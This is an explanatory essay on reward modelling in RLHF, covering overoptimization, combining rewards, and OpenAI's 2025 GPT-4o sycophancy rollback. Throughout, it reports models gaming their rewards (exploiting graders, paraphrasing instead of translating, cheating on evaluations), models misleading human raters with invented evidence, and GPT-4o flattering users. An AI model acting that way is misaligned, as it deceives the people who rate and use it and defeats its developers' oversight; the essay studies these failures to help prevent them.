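Most reward models use the standard formula mentioned earlier, which is called the Bradley–Terry formula. If M is an answer's score, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(M_B − M_A)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce the loss −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model puts A one point ahead, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when she chose B, and a choice of B pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard. If raters prefer A to B in 80% of many comparisons, the gap settles at about 1.39 points, where the formula also gives A an 80% chance of being chosen.

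Raters have to read the prompt before they can compare answers, so *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example of the method, had them pick the best of four answers instead of two. Either way, the training data records which answer the rater picked but not why. If the better answers are usually longer, a reward model can predict most of the choices from word count alone.

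### The penalty for moving away

The language model is then trained to maximise

average M − λ × KL(trained model, starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much training has changed the probabilities of a model's answers. It is the log of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the trained model's answers. If training doubles the probability of half the model's answers and reduces the rest to zero, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

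The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds that the penalty keeps the model's answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

If training could change the probability of every answer freely, the best solution would be to multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(ηM), where M is the answer's score and η = 1/λ, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. As η increases, the penalty weakens, and the model goes from barely changing to giving nearly all the probability to the answers with the highest scores.

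### How the human rating changes

Let H be the rating that people would give an answer if they saw it, and let p be the answer's current probability. Raising η by a tiny amount dη multiplies each p by 1 + (M − M̄)dη, where M̄ is the current mean score. The mean human rating is the sum of pH over all answers, so it changes at the rate

sum of pH(M − M̄) = Cov(H, M).

The covariance is positive when answers with above-average scores tend to have above-average ratings. The corresponding term in Gibbons's formula is f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, which measures how well a metric's mix of tasks matches the mix that creates value. That match is fixed, whereas the covariance depends on which answers the model gives, so training changes it.

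Suppose the starting model gives four answers equally often. The reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 4, and people would rate them 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, so the reward model is wrong only about the fourth, which it overrates by 3.5 points.

| η | Share of the overrated answer | Share of the best answer | Mean score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 25% | 2.32 | 0.89 |
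| 0.5 | 58% | 21% | 2.87 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 83% | 11% | 3.59 | 0.68 |

The covariance starts at 0.22, so the mean human rating rises at first. The rating peaks at just under 0.90 when η is about 0.19. By then the overrated answer is so common that the covariance has fallen to zero, and further training makes the answers worse. With no penalty, the mean human rating would fall to 0.5. The mean score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

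If the best answer improved so that people would rate it 3 instead of 2, but its score stayed at 2, training would treat it as before. The human judgement of that improvement would have no incentive force, even though nobody had broken a promise or given the judgement a low weight in a formula.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this pattern in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the language model's answers were actually improving.

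They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. The other way was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL, the true reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test, since Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then fitted new data up to n = 60,000.

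Larger reward models reached higher peaks in true reward. More labels also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, while making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one. A language model with five times as many parameters gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

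The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They explain the curves with two kinds of error, which correspond roughly to noise and distortion. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any rise in the score comes from the true reward and half from noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. It falls only if there is some other error, such as a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores, even beyond the length where they help.

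A reward model's accuracy also depends on more than its size. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on difficult pairs of translations. From English into Chinese, it picked the translation that people preferred in 86% of pairs, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From German into English, it did worse than GPT-4o, with 59% against 71%.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula above also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained this way. Correcting for answer length did not prevent that rate from declining.

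### How far a given number of labels can take a model

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With N comparisons and a limit of K on the KL, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log N and K).

The reasoning treats training as a search for the best answer among many. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of m random answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. N comparisons cover at most 2N answers and give no information about the rest, so they limit how good an answer we can find. The KL divergence, K, limits how strongly the model can favour the answers it finds. A developer should therefore increase K in line with log N, because a smaller K wastes labels and a larger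 one risks over-optimisation.

If the formula held exactly and K were large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the largest possible gain by only 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the √(log N) curve fitted the highest true reward well. When Aouad and colleagues randomly changed a third of the labels, the results had the same shape but fitted the curve slightly less closely. A plain log N curve fitted almost as well in many cases, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

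These experiments again used a large reward model in place of people. They also selected or reweighted answers the starting model had already written, rather than training a new model. The theory assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality, so it doesn't rule out that labels chosen during training would be more useful.

### Errors that do no harm

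Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers as people do, counting every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why this can mislead. In their simplified model of training, the push on an answer is

its probability × (its score − the mean score).

An error in the learned score hardly matters for a very improbable answer, because each answer's effect on training is weighted by its probability. An error is also usually harmless if the answer still scores below the starting average, since training would make that answer less likely anyway. The exception is the best answer, which training could make much less likely if its score is too low.

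Some errors in the reward model even help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but a probability of only 1%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. If the scores are right, the mean score is −0.44, and training pushes up the mediocre answer 26 times as strongly as the best one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The mean score is then close to 0.8, so the best answer has a small advantage as well as a tiny probability, and training can stall for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the best answer is the only one that training pushes up.

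The result about improbable answers holds only for a limited amount of training. The longer training runs, the rarer an answer has to be for the proof to cover it. An exploit too rare to matter in a short run could therefore become common in a long one.

Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes among answers scoring below the model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the most improvement. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so a developer still can't rely on an accuracy test to tell whether a reward model is good to train on.

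### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

A more direct approach is to estimate how the human rating will respond to the score before any training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, extend the covariance result by one term. For a small KL, the gain in mean human rating is about

A√KL + B × KL, with A = √2 × Cov(H, M) / (standard deviation of M).

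A measures how well the scores and ratings agree at the start. B shows whether the gain is about to slow down or speed up. B tends to be negative if answers with extreme scores have below-average ratings.

For the four answers above, A is 0.21 and B is −0.55. At η = 0.25 the KL is 0.072, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.016, and the actual gain is 0.018. Using A alone would predict 0.056, about three times the actual gain. So a score's correlation with human ratings can look acceptable when the score is about to stop being useful.

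Choi and colleagues tested the formula on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%. These predictions were better than predictions based on A alone or on how closely the raters agreed.

They checked the formula only up to a KL of 0.10, which is very little optimisation. By the usual formula, even picking the better of two answers involves a KL of 0.19, and best-of-1,000 involves 5.9. When they trained a language model, the gain was about half of what the ideal reweighting would have given at the same distance, and they measured it with a reward model rather than human judgements. So a developer can use repeated ratings to spot a score that is a poor target from the outset, but can't yet use them to predict where the peak will be in a full training run.

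### Fresh labels

Training changes the model's answers, so the old labels gradually become less relevant. Suppose one answer in 200 contains an invented reference, and the reward model gives higher scores to answers with references. If a developer compares 2,000 random pairs, only about 20 will include exactly one answer with an invented reference. After training, 30% of answers might contain one. Another 2,000 pairs would then include about 840 of these mixed pairs, and a reward model trained on them would almost certainly learn how raters judge invented references.

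Developers have retrained reward models in this way since at least the 2019 experiments. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the true reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k. They help most when the model has moved far and when β, which drives the decline, is large. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. Fresh labels don't reduce the noise-like part of the error, which affects α. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances are additive. The formula must also fail at some point, because it implies that gains would grow without limit as retraining continued.

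Human labels are most useful when they correct errors that affect training. In the example with four answers, the developer should pay for labels on the overrated one. Correcting its score from 4 to 0.5 would raise the mean human rating at η = 1 from 0.68 to 1.44. A half-point error in the worst answer's score would change the mean by less than 0.01. In general, the most useful comparisons involve answers that the current model often gives and the reward model scores highly.

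A developer who labelled only the answers that the reward model scored highly would never discover excellent answers that it had wrongly scored low. Training would make such answers rarer, and soon no rater would see them. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go on answers chosen regardless of score.

The developer can also use fresh ratings to decide when to stop training, though detecting a large decline takes far fewer ratings than finding the exact peak. In the same example, 200 ratings at η = 0.25 and another 200 at η = 1 would usually be enough to detect the fall from 0.89 to 0.68. Confirming the initial rise from 0.875 to 0.89 would take over 20,000 ratings at each point, even if the raters made no mistakes.

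A developer with no budget for new labels can instead make training more cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the scores may be wrong by some total amount and choose the model whose worst-case regret is smallest. If the errors in the four scores could add up to 4 points, their rule would give the answer scoring 4 a probability of 75% and the answer scoring 2 a probability of 25%. The mean human rating would be 0.875, compared with 0.5 if the model gave only the top-scoring answer.

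The experiments again used a stronger reward model as the judge. This method reached a peak true reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods. A more pessimistic method, which guards against the lowest possible reward instead of the greatest regret, reached only 0.79. A cautious method can therefore lose much of what the reward model learned from the labels.

### Written critiques

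A rater who explains her choice gives the reward model more to learn from. Some newer reward models are language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers often train them only on whether the choice was right, but a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases tested, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. In mathematics this combination was very rare, because it is hard to reach the right number by bad reasoning.

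In one example, a human rater and a reward model both preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The rater chose it because the second answer contained historical inaccuracies. The reward model's explanation described both answers as accurate and cited the first one's good structure. If the model kept judging that way, it would reward well-organised answers even when they were false.

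Wang and colleagues gave the reward model extra credit when its choice was right and its main points matched those in a human critique. This produced better critiques and more accurate choices than training on the choices alone. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained another model to predict the extra credit where no critique existed, and kept updating it as the reward model changed. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

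Critiques help with distortion in particular, because they show which feature of an answer the rater cared about. But a language model has to check whether two critiques match, and that check is another imperfect metric. The version used agreed with human annotators on 86% of cases, in a test of only 49. A version that measured only how many of the human's points appeared in the reward model's critique tended to invite reward hacking, presumably because a critique can score well by mentioning everything.

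### When the raters are wrong

The methods so far aim to make the score agree with the raters, which isn't enough if the raters can be fooled. Gao and colleagues don't study this problem, because their experiments treat the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. They do mention an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

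Suppose a reward model predicts exactly how likely raters are to approve each of three answers, which the starting model gives equally often. One is correct but plain, and 70% of raters approve it. Another is wrong but persuasive, and 90% approve it. The third is wrong and careless, and 10% approve it. As η rises from 0 to 2 to 10, the approval rate rises from 57% to 74% to 88%, while the share of correct answers goes from 33% to 36% to 12%. Training mainly removes the careless answer at first, but later it replaces the correct answer with the persuasive one. More labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because the score already matches their judgement.

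*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happens with real people. The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot site and one on human evaluations of similar answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how their raters checked code. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a passage was right, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

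| | Passages, general reward model | Passages, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 47% | 41% | 30% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 70% | 65% | 48% |

The answers were hardly more likely to be correct than before training. Unlike the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the raters kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

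These figures are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in the original study's code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown, and the table is not a reliable basis for estimating it.

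A developer can look for the problem by having experts check a sample of answers without a time limit and comparing their verdicts with the ordinary raters' approval. In the example with three answers, the ordinary raters would approve 88% of the final model's answers, and the experts would find 12% correct. Experts are too expensive to label everything, so developers also try the AI assistance described earlier. Even a small sample of expert verdicts would show whether to spend the next part of the budget on more labels or on better raters.

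## Adding human judgement to other automated rewards

Human judgement may lose its influence when a developer combines it with other rewards, even if raters judge well and a reward model predicts their choices accurately. A coding assistant might get one reward from a model of human preferences, another for passing unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), a third for following a required format, and more from AI graders or users' clicks. The training program must combine these rewards into a single number for each answer, so the force of the human judgement depends on how it does this.

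### Two rewards and four answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them. If there are several rewards, the program usually adds them up for each answer, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

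Suppose the model writes four answers to a coding prompt. The unit tests give each answer 1 or 0. The preference reward is 0.1 higher for code that raters would like than for code they wouldn't.

| Answer | Preference reward | Test reward | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, raters like it | 0.1 | 1 | +1.09 | +1.41 |
| Passes, raters dislike it | 0 | 1 | +0.90 | 0 |
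| Fails, raters like it | 0.1 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Fails, raters dislike it | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −1.41 |

The two rewards have equal stated weights, but with the usual method, passing the tests adds 1.99 to an answer's advantage and pleasing the raters adds 0.20. Whether each answer becomes more or less likely depends only on the tests, and the preference reward's effective weight is 1%.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are independent and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the total reward's standard deviation. In the example, the correlation is 0.10 for the preference reward and 0.995 for the tests. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, also warns that a high-variance reward can dominate regardless of the weights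 the developer intended.

The result can be worse if the rewards conflict. Suppose the preference reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the other reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.3. The full version of the formula then gives a correlation of about −0.2 between the preference reward and the advantage. On average, training favours answers that raters like less, even though the developer gave their preferences a positive weight.

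Ichihara and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability reward varied more. Training a Llama model with the usual method raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model paraphrased the text in English instead of translating it, which earned a readability score of 0.99. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time, although two other trained models still beat their original versions on the same test.

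A large variance also doesn't mean that a reward is informative. In a simulation from the same paper, a program chose among 50 options and received three rewards based on each option's true value. Random error had a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward and 0.1 in the third. The precision rule from the employment models would give the third reward 10,000 times the weight of the first. Adding the rewards together instead gave the first more influence than the third, and the program learned the more precise rewards slowly or not at all.

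### When every answer passes the tests

When all the answers in a group pass the tests, or all of them fail, only the raters' preference affects the advantages. If all four pass, the totals are 1.1, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1.

All four answers get the same test result in 12.5% of groups if the model passes the tests half the time, and in 66% if it passes 90% of the time. So the judgement gets more force as the model gets better at passing the tests. But the division also magnifies error. In a group where every answer passed, preference rewards that differed by 0.001 would produce the same advantages as rewards that differed by 0.1, even though a difference of 0.001 may mean nothing.

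Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, so the preference reward stays small in every group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tried this on a small model learning to use software tools. One reward ran from −3 to 3 for choosing the right tool and settings, and another was 0 or 1 for following the required format. Without the division, the model learned to choose tools about as well as it did under the usual method, but it got the format right 0% of the time instead of 76%.

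### Giving each reward its own scale

Both papers recommend normalising each reward within the group before adding them up. In the example, each reward then adds 1 or −1 before a final rescaling, so the preference reward has as much influence as the tests. Code that passes the tests but that raters dislike gets the same advantage as code that fails but that they like. A developer who wants the tests to matter more can double their weight, and each reward's influence will roughly match its weight.

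Ichihara and colleagues' version of this method raised Llama's accuracy and readability scores slightly, to 0.66 and 0.69, and the AI judge preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues' version raised the share of correctly formatted tool calls from 76% to 81%. These experiments show that the method keeps one reward from dominating another. The rewards came from rules and other automated scores, so the results don't show how well the method protects human preferences.

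*BalCapRL* (2026), about training models to caption images, proves that the usual method of adding rewards together can't distinguish between answers with the same total, even if their individual scores differ. This is a problem only if the weights are wrong. A developer who values a point of preference as much as a point on the tests should want answers with the same total to be treated alike. Normalising each reward separately helps mainly because developers seldom know what one point on a reward model's scale is worth.

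Even with separate normalisation, adding automated checks can dilute human judgement without any change to its weight. With K uncorrelated rewards, each one produces 1/K of the variance in the sum, so adding four checks to a preference reward would cut the preference reward's share from 100% to 20%. If the four checks all measured the same thing, they would move together and that share would fall to 6%. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), about training caregiver agents, criticises separate normalisation for treating safety as just one of five rewards.

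Separate normalisation can also give too much weight to a reward that almost every answer earns. Suppose 15 of 16 answers to a maths problem stay within a length limit, and half of the 16 are correct. If the one long answer is correct, it gets +1 for correctness but −3.87 for its length. Halving the weight on length still leaves it with a total of −0.94. The two rewards roughly cancel only when that weight is cut to about a quarter.

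This may help explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who tried to train a model to prioritize correct answers over short ones. They cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the number of answers that exceeded the length limit changed little until they cut it to 0.25. Their own explanation is that the model maximizes the easier reward first, whatever the weights.

### Thresholds and gates

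A developer can instead give one reward only if the answer meets a standard on another reward. Liu and colleagues did this by rewarding short answers only when they were correct. The table shows the results on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Summed first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
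| Normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Summed first, length reward gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalised separately, length reward gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version raised accuracy above the starting level, and it still removed most of the long answers. The gate also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable. On an easier set of problems, the gate made no difference to accuracy when the rewards were normalised separately.

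Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, used a rule-based checker as the gate and a reward model to rank answers among those that pass and among those that fail. In one version of their formula, passing answers receive rewards between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on how the reward model ranks them, and failing answers receive between −0.1 and 0.1. A failing answer can therefore never receive a higher reward than a passing one, however highly the reward model rates it. But the reward model still provides some incentive in every group, including groups where every answer fails and the checker alone would provide none.

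This mattered because the checker was often wrong about hard problems. It accepted only 39% of the correct answers, though it also accepted fewer than 2% of the incorrect ones. The reward model accepted up to 92% of the correct answers, but then it also accepted 46% of the incorrect ones. On problems that are hard to check, a model trained with the checker and reward model combined scored 66.3, against 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. Tao and colleagues also found that simply blending the two scores tended to make training unstable. Their reward model specialised in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, so the same design might work less well with a reward model for tone or tact.

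A gate based on tests relies on passes being legitimate. If a model passes by finding the hidden answers, its result will outrank every honest failure, however low raters score it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

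The developer could reverse the gate and reward passing the tests only if the preference score reaches a threshold. The judgement then has strong incentive force near the threshold and none elsewhere, like the cut-offs in teachers' ratings. Above the threshold, the model gains nothing by exploiting the reward model's errors, which limits over-optimisation. In the earlier example, the reward model gave the best answer 2 and an overrated one 4. With a threshold of 2, both would get the same reward. But an excellent answer would also get the same reward as one that only just reached the threshold, so the developer gives up some of the judgement's force to protect against over-optimisation.

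### Adding a weaker score

The added reward may be worse than the preference reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a preference reward model with a second model that scored separate qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The second model was trained on far less high-quality data. In best-of-n sampling, the combined score gave worse results than the preference score alone.

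Zhang and colleagues did better by training one model on both kinds of data and giving it two outputs, a preference score and a set of scores for separate qualities. The preference score alone then worked about as well as the average of both. Learning to tell helpfulness from verbosity seems to have helped the model capture why people preferred an answer. A second measure can therefore be more useful for training the reward model than as another term added to the reward. As in many of these experiments, the final judge was a stronger reward model rather than people.

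AI graders also make errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models, rules and AI graders as imperfect substitutes for what the developer wants. In one of the paper's runs, an AI grader with access to the correct answers scored a small model's solutions to maths problems. The model still learned to exploit the grader, and its true score collapsed.

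Ackermann and colleagues also report that some developers have stopped using the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, on tasks with rule-based rewards. That may be reasonable when the rule is hard to exploit. But a developer who then adds a preference reward without the penalty leaves that reward without a protection it needs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

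The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

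Changes to reward weights that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one, and the reward for user feedback scores it 3 points above. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer is 1 point behind overall. Raising that weight to 35% still leaves the flattering answer 0.25 points behind, but a second increase of the same size, to 50%, puts it 0.5 points ahead. Training then makes flattery increasingly common. A developer who tested either increase alone would have seen nothing wrong.

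OpenAI hasn't published the weights or variances of its rewards, so we can't tell whether the new signal dominated because of its weight, its variance or its interaction with the other changes. It also hasn't said what the primary signal was, so the episode isn't a clear case of a metric crowding out human judgement. A thumbs-up is also a human judgement, though a quick one from someone who may enjoy flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

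Before the launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI also had experienced staff spend time talking to the model, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured it.

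OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Training and release

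Human judgement may have lost force twice in this episode. The primary reward had too little influence on which answers became more likely during training, and the testers' opinion then carried too little weight in the decision to release the update.

The second loss affects people as well as the model. A team that wants to launch its update has a reason to fix whatever could block the launch. If good A/B results are enough to launch, the team gains nothing by making the model less flattering, and may even lose some thumbs-up ratings. The testers' judgement gives the team an incentive only if a bad verdict makes a launch less likely.

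The testers don't seem to have copied the metrics, unlike a supervisor whose judgement drifts towards the count. Some of them reported a problem that the metrics didn't show, but OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight when it decided to launch. Giving the primary reward more weight in training would have made the update less sycophantic, but OpenAI would still have been inclined to overrule its testers about the next problem. Listening to the testers would have stopped this launch but left the rewards uncorrected.

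OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

A test for sycophancy lets OpenAI measure a problem it didn't measure before. The company's promise to heed qualitative signals could help with problems that nobody has thought to measure yet. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because only the company knows how worried its testers were before a launch.

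### How far the comparison with employment holds

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to employment contracts. Neither a contract nor a reward function can cover every situation, but they argue that employment works anyway because law and culture fill the gaps. A machinist's contract pays her 50 cents a valve and doesn't mention taking valves from the next bench, but she knows she mustn't. They propose research on building AI systems that can fill gaps as people do. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, counts their paper among the most important work on the subject, though it came before today's AI agents.

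The comparison works well for distortion. Mechanics sold unneeded springs because they were rewarded for selling them, and a translation model wrote English because the readability formula scored it highly. Measuring the same thing more precisely wouldn't have helped in either case. The comparison also works for competing tasks. Although a model doesn't get tired, it often can't make an answer both shorter and more thorough, so rewarding one comes at the expense of the other.

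An employer limits the weight on a noisy judgement because workers dislike risky pay. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, for which random error in the reward mainly means that training needs more answers to find out which ones are better. If a person rated every answer afresh, a developer could therefore give a noisy but undistorted judgement more weight than an employer could. But a reward model learns from a fixed set of ratings. If it picks up a random error from them, that error becomes a distortion in the metric, because it recurs every time the language model writes a similar answer, and the language model can learn to exploit it.

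The theory of broken promises doesn't carry over to the model, because code applies the reward automatically. The model also can't quit or threaten to stop cooperating. A more accurate unit test can reduce the weight given to human preferences, but not by making a promise less credible.

Pay and reward also have different effects after they stop. If the firm ends the machinist's bonus, she can go back to working quickly the next morning. Training changes the model, so its habits remain after the reward is removed. OpenAI couldn't undo the sycophancy by removing the reward for user feedback, and had to bring back an earlier version of the model.

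Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, because the agents act quickly, at large scale and for reasons that people can't interpret. This problem arises after deployment. During training, the developer has more control over the agent than any employer has over an employee, but has to write down in advance everything it wants to reward.

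The company can still break its promises to the people around the model, so the theory may apply to them too. Suppose OpenAI's testers expect the company to delay a launch if they find something worrying. A delay is expensive, and good A/B results make it look unnecessary. If the company ignores the testers a few times, they may stop looking so carefully. With better automated tests, their carelessness would do less harm to the company, so it would have less reason to keep its promise. This is the fallback argument with the testers in the machinist's place. It is an inference from the theory, and OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that testers lost trust or made less effort.

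### Whether cheap metrics make developers buy less judgement

A developer can use less human judgement without breaking a promise, by no longer paying for it. Suppose raters would find 80 serious faults in a batch of answers for $8,000, and each fault found is worth $200 to the developer. The ratings are worth $16,000, so the developer buys them. If free unit tests then find 60 of the same 80 faults, the raters add only 20, worth $4,000. That is less than the ratings cost, so it makes sense for the developer to stop buying them.

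If the tests found only 30 of the faults, the raters would find another 50, worth $10,000, which would still justify their cost. A cheap metric therefore reduces the value of judgement much less when the two find different faults than when they find the same ones. It can also make judgement cheaper. If 60% of answers fail the tests, raters need to read only the other 40%.

The developer makes a mistake if it uses the metric to decide what the judgement is worth. Suppose it buys the ratings for a trial period and checks whether the model's test results improve. The 50 faults that only raters can find don't appear in those results, so the $8,000 looks wasted. Training can make this worse, because the model learns to avoid the faults that tests catch while the others become more common. A decision to drop the raters may therefore be right at first and wrong a few months later.

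We don't know how often developers make this mistake. Ackermann and colleagues say that updating a reward with fresh data during training can be costly. Their method avoids that cost by steering training away from answers where a small change would sharply alter the reward. Zhang and colleagues say that high-quality human ratings are hard to scale and that AI graders' ratings are often poor. Both papers show why developers look for substitutes, but neither measures whether a developer with a good metric buys fewer ratings than it otherwise would.

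The GPT-4o episode is better evidence about whether developers heed human judgement than about whether they pay for it. OpenAI had already paid its testers and had their opinions. By OpenAI's account, favourable user tests tipped its decision towards launching the update, but it might have launched without those tests because the testers' doubts were vague. Afterwards, it promised more hands-on testing, so a visible failure can raise a developer's demand for human judgement even when its metrics are improving.

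A developer could find out how much its metrics sway it by asking for a provisional launch decision based on the testers' reports alone, just as the supervisor rates the valves before seeing the count. If good numbers nearly always overturned a provisional no, the testers would have little force, whatever the launch rules were. To learn whether the numbers deserved that much trust, the developer would have to follow up cases where the testers and the metrics disagreed, including some versions it didn't launch. It could give those versions to a small group of volunteers for longer than a normal A/B test and have experts read what the model told them.
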